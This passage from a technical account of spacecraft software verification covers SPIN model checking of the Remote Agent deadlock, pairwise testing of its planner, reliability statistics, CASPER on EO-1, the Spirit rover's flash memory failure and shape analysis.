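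The group reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model that kept the operations on the lock table and little else. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took another week. They checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that the tasks relying on a broken property always stop. They wrote the latter as

□ (property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

where □ means "at every point in the run" and ◇ means "at that point or some later one". Testing can't establish a property of this form, because a test that ends before the tasks have stopped leaves open whether they would have stopped later.

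Using SPIN, the group found five errors. One violated the rule about releasing locks. The programmers had protected each task against interruption except while it was releasing its lock, so if the daemon stopped a task at that moment, the task ended with its lock still in place. Three errors violated the rule about broken properties, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. One of the three was in the daemon, which could miss an event that occurred after it checked for events but before it went to sleep, as task A later did. The group recommended a critical section to prevent this. Remote Agent's programmers said that they would probably not have found the errors otherwise.

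The programmers wrote the code that failed in flight only after the study had ended, so the mistake still reached space. Havelund and colleagues add that the study was meant to evaluate the technique, and that they had neither the mandate nor the staff to verify the whole executive.

Ron Garret, who designed the language the team used to program the executive, gives another reason in *LISP in Space*, a CoRecursive interview from decades later. He recalls a formal proof that programs in this language could not deadlock if programmers used only its own constructs. One programmer could not get a task to work that way and called a lower-level LISP function instead. Garret blames himself for never explaining the restriction. The published code fragment fits his account, since it reads the event counter with LISP's double-colon notation for accessing a package's internal names. But "proof" may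 be too strong a word, because Havelund and colleagues describe only a check of a simplified model, and that check found errors in the services underneath the language.

### Exploring states instead of orderings

Many orderings lead to the same state, and SPIN explores what follows from each state only once, so it didn't have to try every ordering. In the example of two ten-step tasks, each task can be at one of 11 positions, so there are only 121 pairs of positions.

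This helps only up to a point, because ten such tasks have 11¹⁰ combinations of positions, about 26 billion, even before counting the values of their variables. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion. A single counter with no upper limit, like the ones in Remote Agent's events, makes the number of states infinite.

SPIN explores fewer states by using a technique called partial-order reduction. If one task's next step changes only the camera's settings and another's changes only the radio's, the result is the same whichever goes first. SPIN can then explore one order and skip the other, as long as the property being checked does not depend on the state in between. For two ten-step tasks that share nothing, it can explore a single ordering with 21 states instead of all 121. In Remote Agent, the order of the check, the sleep and the signal affects the result, so SPIN keeps the orderings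 that matter for the deadlock.

With this technique and a small enough model, the 1997 runs typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states. The longest took about 20 seconds and the largest used about 7 megabytes of memory. Nearly all the effort went into writing the model.

### What a simplified model can hide

Havelund and colleagues simplified the LISP code by judgement and did not prove that the model preserved its errors. For example, they limited the number of tasks and properties, so the model could not show a fault that needed more tasks than it contained. They acknowledge that they may have left out errors in this way. All the errors they found in the model were also in the LISP code, so none were false alarms, but this does not show whether the model missed any. Engineers can identify a false alarm by checking the reported error against the program, but a missed error gives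 them no report to check.

In a model made after the flight, the group kept the number of states finite by having the counter run 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If three signals arrive between two of A's checks, the model's counter is back where it started, and A sleeps. In the real program the counter has gone up by three, and A carries on. This simplification could cause a false alarm, because A sleeps when it would not in the program, or hide a fault that follows from A carrying on.

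The group later built a tool that simplifies the program without hiding faults. It removes the counters and keeps only chosen yes-or-no facts about them, such as whether A's saved value equals the event's counter. If the two are equal when a signal arrives, the simplified program records that they now differ. When the remaining facts don't determine whether a fact is true or false, the model checker tries both. The simplified program can do everything the original can, and possibly more, so a proof that it never deadlocks also applies to the original, as in Sirjani's chain of refinements. The tool uses an automatic prover to work out these updates, but a person has to choose the facts well.

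### Diagnosis and the patch that stayed on Earth

The flight team found the fault within a day. The executive still accepted low-level commands, so they could query it from the ground. Garret told CoRecursive that they requested a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for, and that one process was clearly waiting for something that should already have happened. He also remembers freeing the stuck task by sending it an event, after which the run continued. Nayak and colleagues, writing in the same year as the flight, report instead that the team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met. Their account is probably more reliable.

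The team quickly wrote a patch and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. They tested both overnight in about ten hours. The Deep Space 1 managers accepted the new run but rejected the patch because they thought it needed more testing. They also judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours, given how rarely it had appeared on the ground.

This last reason was weak, since the same ground tests had given no warning of the first deadlock, but the decision was still sensible. A second deadlock would have stalled an experiment that controllers could switch off with a single command, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if that happened. An error in the patch, however, could have had effects that nobody had tested. The experiment's review board had followed similar reasoning before the flight, when it rejected six of the last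 ten changes developers proposed. The run on Friday 21 May met the remaining objectives without a deadlock. A lost message did leave Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state, but the error turned out to be harmless.

That afternoon, the Ames group began testing its own methods. Its members had the executive's source code and knew the fault involved communication between two processes, but the flight team had not told them where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these to colleagues without saying what they suspected, and by Sunday morning the colleagues had built a small model in which SPIN found the deadlock.

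The weekend exercise shows that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly. It is weaker evidence that the tool would have found the fault in the whole executive before launch, because people had already narrowed the search and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

### From handwritten models to source code

The group wrote the weekend model in Java instead of SPIN's own language. After the 1997 study, they had spent eight months building Java PathFinder, a program that translates Java into SPIN's language automatically. A programmer could then check a Java program for deadlocks, or for violations of conditions written into its code, without making a separate model by hand. Automatic translation removes one source of error, since a handwritten model may accidentally differ from the program. It also makes rechecking code after each change practical, which matters when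 the fault is in code that programmers add later.

Remote Agent did not get the full benefit of translation because it was written in LISP, and the group had to rewrite the suspicious part in Java by hand. Translation also copies every detail of the program into the model, including details that make the state space too large, so someone has to simplify the program before or after translating it.

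The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, had about 120 parallel tasks in its software. JPL used a tool to extract SPIN models from the C code, but its engineers wrote models of some larger subsystems by hand.

### A race condition on Perseverance

Race conditions still occur in flight software. NASA's Perseverance rover rebooted in the middle of a drive on its 390th Martian day. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, trace the reboot to a race between the module that tracks the rover's position and orientation and the module that manages its data. The position module received a message to save its current estimate as a file, but the programmers had written no response to that message for the state the module was in.

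The module contained an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition and reports a failure if it is false. On Perseverance, assertions stay active throughout the mission, and a failed one stops all operations and reboots the rover into a safe mode. The rover did not drive for four more days, including a weekend when nobody was planning drives. In the first 562 Martian days, a fatal software error interrupted only this drive.

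Because of the assertion, the rover stopped at once and sent a short description of the error, which made its fault much easier to notice than Remote Agent's. Engineers discovered Remote Agent's deadlock only when an expected command failed to appear. An assertion inside task A would not have caught the deadlock, because a sleeping task runs no code. Detecting a deadlock requires something outside the task, such as a timer that raises an alarm when a wait goes on too long.

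As with Remote Agent, the operators worked around the fault without first changing the flight software. The same position data reached Earth by another route, so they changed their standard commands to stop the rover from writing that file, and driving resumed.

Perseverance's engineers had tested the software heavily before this. They used fuzzers to send random commands to a simulator that runs the rover's flight software, and found tens of fatal bugs. They designed the simulator to be deterministic so that planners could rely on its predictions. But this means that the same commands and starting state always produce the same order of events, so repeating a simulation cannot reveal a fault that needs a different order.

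## Testing Remote Agent's planner

Remote Agent's executive deadlocked because of the order in which its tasks ran. The planner varied between runs because it made some choices at random. It also had to handle billions of possible combinations of goals and spacecraft conditions, and nobody on Earth would check a plan before the executive carried it out. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested the planner.

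### How the planner built a plan

When the executive needed a plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and sent the planner a description of the spacecraft's condition. Another component supplied the goals for the next few days. The planner then had a set time, typically one to four hours, to produce a schedule.

The schedule had parallel timelines, such as one for the camera and one for the direction in which the spacecraft pointed. A model of the spacecraft contained the rules connecting them. For example, the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it. The planner used heuristic backtracking search, which works roughly like this:

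1. It picks a requirement that the unfinished plan does not yet meet, such as pointing the camera at the asteroid.
2. It chooses a way to meet it, such as turning before an engine firing instead of after. Rules of thumb (the heuristics) favour some options, and a pseudo-random generator settles choices that remain open.
3. It adds the activity to the plan and looks for conflicts.
4. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back to its most recent choice and tries another option.

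If the planner makes a bad choice early on, its search can take much longer, because it may try every combination of later choices before it reconsiders the early one.

The planner could fail by running out of time before finding a plan, or by producing a plan that broke a rule for operating the spacecraft. Smith and colleagues accepted that some timeouts would always remain, because for some inputs a plan exists but the search cannot find it in time. They aimed to show that the planner would succeed on all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

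As with the robot's route planner, changing the random seed can change the plan or cause a timeout. A planner that never backtracks, like the one on the Perseverance rover, has a steadier running time but can miss a plan that a longer search would find.

### Choosing the test cases

The team described each input by 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the condition of the camera, the length of each turn and the seed. Many of these had a huge or infinite range, so a tester picked a few values for each, using judgement where possible and otherwise taking a high, a middle and a low value. The seed, for example, could be any whole number, and the team tested three. The chosen values still allow about 30 billion combinations, including some that the rules exclude.

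To get down to a manageable number, the team used all-pairs (or pairwise) testing, which covers every combination of values for any two parameters. Here is a small example with three parameters:

| Test | Camera switch | Camera | Mission profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Healthy | 12-hour |
| 2 | Off | Faulty | 6-day |
| 3 | Ready | Healthy | 6-day |
| 4 | Ready | Faulty | 12-hour |

There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests include every pair of values. The reduction is much greater with more parameters, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. However, the tests can miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of three values. For instance, none of the four tests has the switch off, a healthy camera and the 6-day profile.

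An all-pairs case differs from normal conditions in several ways, so if it fails, the cause is hard to identify. The team therefore added an all-values set, in which each case changed only one parameter from a baseline known to produce a valid plan. If one of these cases failed, the changed parameter was responsible.

Under this design, only the baseline inputs were certain to run with all three seeds. A pass on any other case usually showed only that one sequence of random choices had led to a good plan.

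Smith and colleagues give the total as 289 test cases, but their figures add up to 267: 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 for the planner's interfaces. They do not explain the difference of 22, but they may have counted the interface cases twice.

Running and analysing the cases took about six work-weeks for each software release. Around half of this went into updating and debugging the tests after changes elsewhere, and most of the rest into reviewing results and handling bug reports. Running the cases took only a tenth of a work-week of human effort.

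### Deciding whether a plan was right

The team automated two oracles. One checked whether the planner had produced a plan in time. The other loaded the plan into a database and checked it against requirements written in formal logic. Like the oracle for the robot's route planner, it passed any plan that met the requirements.

The correctness oracle also checked each plan against the rules in the spacecraft model. This could reveal a fault in the search program, but not an error in the model, because the plan and the check both relied on that model. The team therefore wrote a separate, smaller set of requirements and had spacecraft engineers review an English translation of them. A missing requirement or a bad translation could still let a wrong plan pass.

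The timeout oracle was easy to write, but its results were hard to interpret. The planner may find no plan because the goals are impossible, and Smith and colleagues note that deciding whether arbitrary goals are possible is at least as hard as planning. Analysts had to search the planner's record of its choices for excessive backtracking or compare it with the record of a similar case that had succeeded.

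### The bugs they found

| Kind of bug | All-values tests | Further bugs from all-pairs tests | Other tests and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The all-values and all-pairs sets together caught 88% of the timeout and wrong-plan bugs, but only about half of the others. These are percentages of the known bugs, so they don't measure how many remained.

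The all-pairs tests helped most with timeouts. Smith and colleagues suggest that timeouts often come from several constraints interacting, and that changing one parameter is less likely to trigger such an interaction. They also describe a bug that the all-pairs tests missed because it depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while integrating the software.

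Most of the tests used small variations on the two sets of goals that the team expected to use in flight. Shortly before the flight, managers cut the main scenario from six days to two. The paper is inconsistent about the result. According to one passage, the new goals exposed no new bugs, but according to another, the tighter schedule caused more backtracking and new timeouts. The team may not have counted those timeouts as bugs, but a timeout still leaves the spacecraft without a plan.

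### Coverage of a model

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a planner has been tested, as it is for a neural network. Bernard and colleagues explain that Remote Agent's reasoning algorithms stay the same from one spacecraft to the next, while the models change. Generating a handful of plans could therefore run every line of the search program and still leave most of the model's rules, and nearly all combinations of them, untested.

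In 2000, Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure designed for planners. They proposed counting how many of the model's constraints a set of tests exercises, and in how many different ways. They also suggested testing combinations of goals that compete for the same resource, such as power.

Muscettola tried a related idea by hand. Just before the flight, the team worked out 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between them. They found two new bugs and calculated that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible start times. This is the closest the paper comes to a reliability figure, but it covers only one parameter and one set of goals.

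The planner showed no faults in flight, but the flight lasted only a few days. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". They could not say how likely the planner was to fail on a new input.

### How many successful runs are enough

Suppose that each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough runs that this chance is no more than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

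n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If all 289 planner cases had been random and had succeeded, they would have supported an upper limit of about 1.03% on the failure rate. With 267 cases, the limit would be about 1.1%, so the paper's discrepancy between the two counts makes little difference here.

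But the planner's cases do not support even the 1% figure. The calculation applies to inputs that testers draw at random, with the frequencies that the software will meet in use. Remote Agent's testers chose boundary values and unusual combinations, which is a better way to find bugs but doesn't show how often those conditions arise. The all-values cases were also far from independent, because they were so similar to the baseline. And some runs failed. Fixing a bug produced a new program, and its success on the same cases was weak evidence because the programmers had changed it to pass them.

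Testers could have used random trials to answer the narrower question of how often the planner fails on one fixed set of inputs. If runs with 299 randomly chosen seeds all succeeded, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of seeds fail on those inputs. Three successful runs would rule out only failure rates above 63% at the same confidence.

### Butler and Finelli on ultra-high reliability

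Some systems need a far lower failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

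They also examine two apparent ways around this. The first is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Three mediocre versions could make an extremely reliable system if they failed independently. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, however, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough.

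The argument has an exception for systems that run rarely in use but quickly in tests. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A spacecraft planner also runs rarely, but each run takes longer. If a workstation could produce and check a plan in a minute, the 30,000 runs needed to support a failure rate limit of one in 10,000 would take three weeks. A limit of one in a billion would take about 5,700 years. Testing can therefore support modest claims about a planner, provided that someone can say which inputs it will receive. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

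Butler and Finelli's calculation also requires a constant failure rate. If the rate changes, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of a mission, starting each test from a state typical of that stage. This makes testing even harder for software whose memory structures change, such as a planner that edits the same plan for weeks.

### CASPER on the EO-1 satellite

CASPER is a planner of this kind. JPL installed it on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite, as part of software that looks for events such as eruptions and floods in the satellite's images and schedules further pictures. The software began commanding observations in January 2004. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* records more than 3,000 autonomous data acquisitions by August 2005, after the formal trials.

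Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that CASPER starts from a plan that may contain conflicts and repairs them one at a time until none remain. For example, if new observations would overfill the data recorder, it may move or delete an observation, or add an activity that frees space. The developers removed the code for backtracking search because they did not need it.

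The EO-1 team could not test every combination either. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, calculated that even two values per parameter would give more than 68 billion cases of a few hours each. They used three sets of tests, and each case simulated seven days of operations:

- The baseline set used the expected sequence of activities and values.
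- The random set drew values from a bell curve around the expected ones. Some versions of it favoured unusual or extreme values.
- The environmental set also varied the effects of commands and changed the spacecraft's state unexpectedly during the run.

Before the flight, *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, set out an earlier plan that also included about 150 single-parameter cases and fewer than 100 pairwise ones. Cichy and colleagues do not list these cases among their sets, but NASA JPL's later report still lists them, so it is unclear how many the team ran.

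Before flying a new version, the team required a simulated year on workstations without an identified failure, a month on faster flight-like computers and a week on the flight testbeds. The year amounted to 52 week-long test cases. If these were independent and resembled real operations, 52 successes would limit the failure rate to about 5.6% per week. The flight testbeds best reproduced the timing of the real computer, but one successful week on them would rule out only failure rates above 95%.

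One of the oracles was less likely than Remote Agent's to share an error with the planner's models. Its developers wrote it without knowledge of those models, and it checked the actual commands against the spacecraft's safety rules.

### CASPER's memory budget

CASPER allocated memory dynamically in flight. Tran and colleagues report that it had 40 megabytes for its code and heap, and the heap took 32 of them. They reduced the code from 12 megabytes to 5 by removing features and rewriting standard data structures to use less code, which reduced speed somewhat.

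Heap size limited the length of the plan. A week of operations included more than 100 observations, each of which expanded into over 78 activities, and the total of more than 7,800 activities would have exhausted the heap. For the next release, the developers were preparing to have the planner outline the week and work out details only for the next 24 hours, deleting past observations as it went. At 100 observations a week, that leaves about 1,100 detailed activities at a time. CASPER also reported its heap use to the ground so that operators could notice a memory leak.

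### What went wrong in orbit

Tran, Chien and colleagues report in *Safe Agents in Space* that errors in the spacecraft models were the most common cause of trouble. In July 2004, the software did not start sending images to Earth because a rule required the transmitter's voltage to be correct before the transmitter was switched on. On the real satellite, the voltage reached that level only afterwards. The testbed had no transmitter and always supplied the "on" values, so every ground test had satisfied the rule.

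In January 2005, operators switched the satellite's transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model did not allow it to switch on a transmitter that was already on, so CASPER deleted the next planned contact. The operators then switched the transmitter off, which removed the conflict, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its start time was too close. A test that checked only the satellite's state just before the missed contact would have found nothing wrong.

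Timing also differed from the ground tests. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, describes a flight test in November 2003 during which the data recorder switched off. At the end of a recording, the processor was 80% busy on the testbed but 100% busy in orbit. A routine memory-checking task therefore got no processor time for more than eight seconds, which triggered a shutdown that the available documentation did not mention. The team found the cause after two and a half weeks by reading the code.

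For later releases, the team replaced its exhaustive tests with tests of whatever had changed, because the full set took months for "little payoff". This was a reasonable way to save time, but it is less reliable when programs share memory. In January 2005, soon after a new release, CASPER crashed while the satellite was apparently idle, and the team could not reproduce the crash on the ground. They reviewed the new features and found that a program for summarising science data was writing its results to the wrong address, inside CASPER's memory. The damage appeared later and in a different program from the one that had changed. CASPER's heap had a fixed limit and operators could monitor its use, but neither precaution stops another program from overwriting a plan.

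## The Spirit rover's memory failure

CASPER's operators could watch its heap for signs of a leak. NASA's Spirit rover, which landed on Mars in January 2004, also recorded its free memory, but few people on its software team knew about the figures. On its eighteenth Martian day, or sol, the rover ran out of memory, and its computer kept restarting for most of the next three days.

The fault was in a file-system library that came with the rover's commercial operating system, VxWorks. No planner or other autonomous algorithm caused it. But the library kept a data structure whose size depended on what the rover had done since launch, and a planner's search tree or an agent's notes can grow in the same way.

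### Sols 18 to 33

The fullest account is Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. Reeves was the architect of the rover's software, and Neilson led the work on its responses to faults.

On the morning of Sol 18, 21 January, Spirit's signal stopped 14 minutes early. The operators blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Over the rest of the day, the rover answered some commands with a "beep", a short signal that carries no data, but it missed its scheduled communication sessions, direct to Earth and through an orbiter. On Sol 19, an orbiter picked up two minutes and 20 seconds of filler data. A garbled packet arrived on Sol 20, and *Spirit is "In Recovery"* (Rayl, 2004) reports that it was dated 2053.

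Later on Sol 20 the team received usable data, which showed that the computer had restarted many times. The engineers ordered the rover to shut down to save power, but it was still responding to commands fifty minutes later.

On Sol 21 the team got Spirit running without its flash memory, which holds data when the power is off. Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was due to land within 12 hours. The team deleted old files on Sol 27 and erased the flash file system on Sol 32, and Spirit resumed its scientific work on Sol 33.

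### How deleted files used up memory

Spirit's main file system had 224 megabytes of flash. To work faster, the library kept a description of the directories and files as a linked structure in RAM, the computer's working memory. RAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the library rebuilt this structure from the flash each time the computer started.

A directory on the flash was a list with one entry for each file. When a program deleted a file, the library freed the file's space on the flash but kept its entry, changing the first letter of the name to a code that means "deleted". A new file in the same directory could reuse the entry, but until then it took up RAM as if the old file still existed. The RAM a directory needed therefore depended on the most files it had ever held at once, which Reeves and Neilson call its "high water mark".

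Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each entry takes 200 bytes of RAM.

| Directory | Most files ever held | Files now | RAM in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to Mars | 3,000 | 0 | 600 kilobytes |
| Images | 1,200 | 400 | 240 kilobytes |
| Motor records | 800 | 600 | 160 kilobytes |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 kilobytes |

This rover has 1,000 files but uses enough RAM for 5,000. If it saves 500 more images, its RAM use stays the same, because the new images reuse some of the 800 deleted entries in the images directory. If it saves 500 motor records instead, the first 200 reuse deleted entries and the other 300 need another 60 kilobytes of RAM. A tester who knew only the number of files and the free space on the flash could not predict which of the two would increase RAM use.

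A limit on the number of files does not solve the problem. Spirit's software allowed at most 8,192 data products (sets of results with descriptions attached), and the developers believed that this also limited the size of the file system. But directories can hold their largest number of files at different times. With a limit of L files and D directories, the structure can grow to D × L entries even though the rover never holds more than L files at once. Under a limit of 8,192 files, ten directories could accumulate 81,920 entries.

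### Two wrong settings

The library started with a private area of 256 kilobytes for this structure. Whenever the area filled up, the library's settings let it take another 256 kilobytes from the system's free memory, with no maximum. Spirit normally had a little over 4 megabytes free, enough for about 16 of these additions.

The other wrong setting determined what happened when a request for memory failed. Reeves and Neilson write that the file operation should have failed, which would have left the rest of the software running. Instead, the memory manager suspended the task that made the request and did not report an error.

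The rover project's rule against allocating memory after start-up should have prevented this. But the rule was only a convention, and JPL enforced it only for its own code, not for the software it bought. The library also borrowed and returned temporary buffers during normal operation, which was harmless but got developers and testers used to seeing free memory go up and down.

Engineers have disagreed about what to call the fault. Reeves and Neilson blame a design flaw in the library, while NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) gives the cause as incorrect settings. Groce, Havelund and colleagues, in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, argue that strictly speaking neither the library nor the rover's software had a bug, because each behaved as described, but that limited testing had left their combined behaviour poorly understood. Memory use kept growing because of how the library handled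 deleted files, and the settings allowed that growth to disable the whole rover. With the right settings, Spirit might still have become unable to save new files, but it would probably have stayed in contact with Earth.

### A correct alarm and a useless restart

The first failure came while Spirit was calibrating the motor of a mirror in one of its instruments. The calibration produced many files recording the motor's movements. When the task that wrote them to flash needed more memory, the memory manager suspended it.

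Spirit had a run-time monitor that continuously looked for suspended tasks. It found this one and reset the computer, as its designers intended. A reset clears the RAM, which is enough to remove many faults, but the record of deleted files was on the flash. By Sol 19 the rover was probably in a loop:

1. The computer starts, and the library reads every directory on the flash, including the deleted entries.
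2. The library rebuilds the same structure and takes up the free memory again.
3. A task tries to create a file, which needs still more memory.
4. The memory manager suspends the task.
5. The monitor detects the suspended task and orders another reset.

If a severe error occurred during start-up, the software delayed the reset to give people on Earth time to step in. It waited 15 minutes the first time, 15 the second and an hour the third, and then repeated the pattern. This averages two resets an hour, and Rayl reports more than 125 in all. Resets cut off radio sessions and interrupted incoming commands. The session that revealed the loop succeeded because it fell within one of the hour-long waits.

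Spirit also had two copies of its software and loaded them alternately, which would have helped if one had been damaged. But both copies read the same directories, so they failed in the same way.

The memory shortage also explains the pattern of beeps and silences. Before an ordinary radio session, the software wrote a file listing the data on board, and on the afternoon of Sol 18 writing this file was enough to exhaust the memory. The rover could still send beeps because they didn't require the file.

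Restarting is a common response to software faults in spacecraft. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents, most of them in aerospace, and judged that a restart would have cleared only four, not including Spirit's. One of the four was the failure of a Patriot missile battery to intercept a Scud in 1991, caused by a rounding error that had grown while its computer ran. Restarting removes an error that builds up during a run, but not one that the computer reads back from storage.

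The figure of four in 55 probably makes restarts look less effective than they are. Prokop collected failures with serious consequences or close calls, and a fault that a restart clears within a minute seldom leads to either. The figure is better evidence against relying on restarts alone than against using them at all. *Mars Code* (Holzmann, 2014) also reports that JPL's study of past anomalies found that standard fault protection can itself have side effects that make missions fail.

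### A lock held by a suspended task

The library used a lock to stop two tasks from changing the file system at the same time. The task that ran out of memory was holding this lock when the memory manager suspended it. The suspended task could not release the lock, so every other task that needed the file system had to wait.

One of these tasks read stored data for transmission, which is why Earth received live readings but no recordings. Another prepared new blocks of telemetry for the radio. Because that task was stuck, the transmitter kept sending the last block in its buffer, and on Sol 20 the team received 11 identical copies.

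The shutdown routine was also waiting, because it had to stop the file system before turning off the computer and had no time limit for doing so. Spirit's electronics therefore stayed on overnight and drained the batteries. Early on Sol 21, a separate battery-protection circuit, which still worked because it did not depend on the file system, disconnected the batteries. The rover came back on when sunlight reached its solar panels.

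The failure on Spirit spread because a task stopped inside a critical section, the mechanism that would have prevented the deadlock in Remote Agent. An engineer checking the locks for deadlocks would have assumed that every request for memory succeeds, and so would have missed this.

### Why the tests missed it

The team's longest operational test lasted ten days, mission manager Jennifer Trosper said in Rayl's report, and the failure came on Sol 18. The test rover also began with fewer files than Spirit had when it landed. Spirit's turns, manoeuvres and radio sessions during the seven-month journey had left files on the rover, and testers had not repeated all of them when they rehearsed the launch, flight and landing. After Spirit landed, the operators also produced more data, and more kinds of data, than they had in the tests.

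Another reason, Reeves says in Rayl (2004), *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, is that the team tested only up to the largest number of files it believed the rover would ever produce. A full set of files in new directories is an easier test than the same number in directories that have already been filled and emptied. The tester of the robot's route planner made a similar mistake by starting every trial with an empty search tree.

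Some developers knew before launch that the library could take extra memory. They left its settings provisional and planned to choose final values after measuring how often it took extra memory and the most it ever used. The project had three years from concept to launch, and nobody finished the investigation. No test had failed, so the developers were under no pressure to return to it.

After the failure, engineers looked again at the results of one operational test and found that free memory had been falling. Nobody had analysed these figures at the time. The rover sent them at low priority and in a format that the usual analysis tools did not read. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything but a longer test would have exposed the failure. That seems too pessimistic, since this test had already recorded the decline. An automatic check that free memory returned to its earlier level after each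 simulated day might have caught the decline.

Mike Deliman, the operating system's chief engineer on the project, said in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Mike Deliman* that JPL had recognised a possible problem and sent Spirit routines to clear out old files. Some did not arrive intact, and the team planned to resend them on Sol 19, one day too late. Reeves and Neilson do not mention this attempt, and they write that the developers did not know how the library handled deleted files. The routines might not have worked, because deleting files did not shrink the structure in RAM unless whole directories were removed too.

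### Recovery and repair

The command that rescued Spirit set a few bits in a hardware register. The software checked these bits as it started and, if they were set, did not use the flash file system. In this "crippled mode", it created an empty file system in RAM under the same name, so the other programs worked without changes. The RAM file system had about a tenth of the space and lost its contents when the power went off. The register lost its contents too, so the team had to resend the command each day.

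With the rover under control, engineers confirmed that loading the flash file system needed more RAM than was available. They deleted thousands of files, many of them from the flight to Mars, along with their directories. Spirit then started normally. The repeated resets had corrupted some of the remaining data, so the team erased the flash and built a new file system, working in small pieces and checking both copies of the rover's software after each one.

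For both rovers, the operators adopted a rule to stop all scientific and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes, which would leave room for three more of the library's 256-kilobyte steps. They also began deleting data within 24 hours of its arrival on Earth instead of 48, and gave the memory readings a higher priority.

New software introduced in April 2004 removed deleted entries from the directories at each start-up, before the library built its structure in RAM. Because the rovers normally turned their computers off at night, this limited the build-up of deleted entries to about a day's worth. The software could also enter crippled mode automatically after repeated resets, and its shutdown routine no longer waited indefinitely for the file system.

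Reeves and Neilson say the correct change was to give the library a fixed amount of memory, but the team did not make it. The change was simple, but nobody knew how the rest of the software would behave when the fixed area filled up. Finding out would have required a long test programme and delayed the other improvements, and the team expected the rovers to have limited lives. The team's decision was probably right for rovers already on Mars, and it resembles the Deep Space 1 managers' rejection of an insufficiently tested patch. For later missions, JPL developed its own flash file system with static memory allocation.

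## Formal tools tried on rover code and a flight file system

JPL's new file system could not outgrow its memory, but it still had to keep files and directories linked together correctly. Linked structures such as lists and trees are hard for tools to verify. A list can have any length, so a tool cannot check every possible one. Programs also reach the cells of a list through pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, and two pointers may hold the same address, which is called aliasing.

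### One cell with two names

Suppose a rover keeps its plan as a list of three cells sorted by start time. The variable `plan` points to the first cell, and the camera program has its own pointer, `photo`, to the second.

```
plan → [turn, 10:00] → [photograph, 10:20] → [transmit, 10:40] → end
                                ↑
                              photo
```

The camera is slow to warm up, so its program uses `photo` to move the photograph to 10:50. The line of code that does this changes one number and does not refer to the plan, but it leaves the list out of order. At 10:40 the executive searches the list for activities that are due. It stops at the first one not yet due, because every later cell should have a later time. The search now stops at the photograph, so the transmission starts ten minutes late.

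Reserving memory at start-up does not prevent this. If programs refer to cells in a fixed array by position, two programs can still hold the same position number.

A tool without information about which pointers share a memory cell has to allow for every possible grouping. There are 5 groupings for three pointers, 52 for five and 115,975 for ten.

### Shape analysis

Shape analysis is a static analysis that determines what forms a program's linked data structures can take, such as a list that ends or one that loops back on itself. The analyser tracks separately each memory cell that a variable points to directly. It merges the rest into summary cells, each standing for one or more real cells.

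A loop might move a pointer p along a list from start to end. At first, p points to the first cell, and a summary cell stands for the rest. To move p forward, the analyser splits one cell off the summary and covers both the case where that cell is the last and the case where more remain. After a few steps, it has a summary cell behind p, the cell at p and another summary cell ahead. A further step produces the same arrangement, so the analyser can stop, having covered lists of every length.

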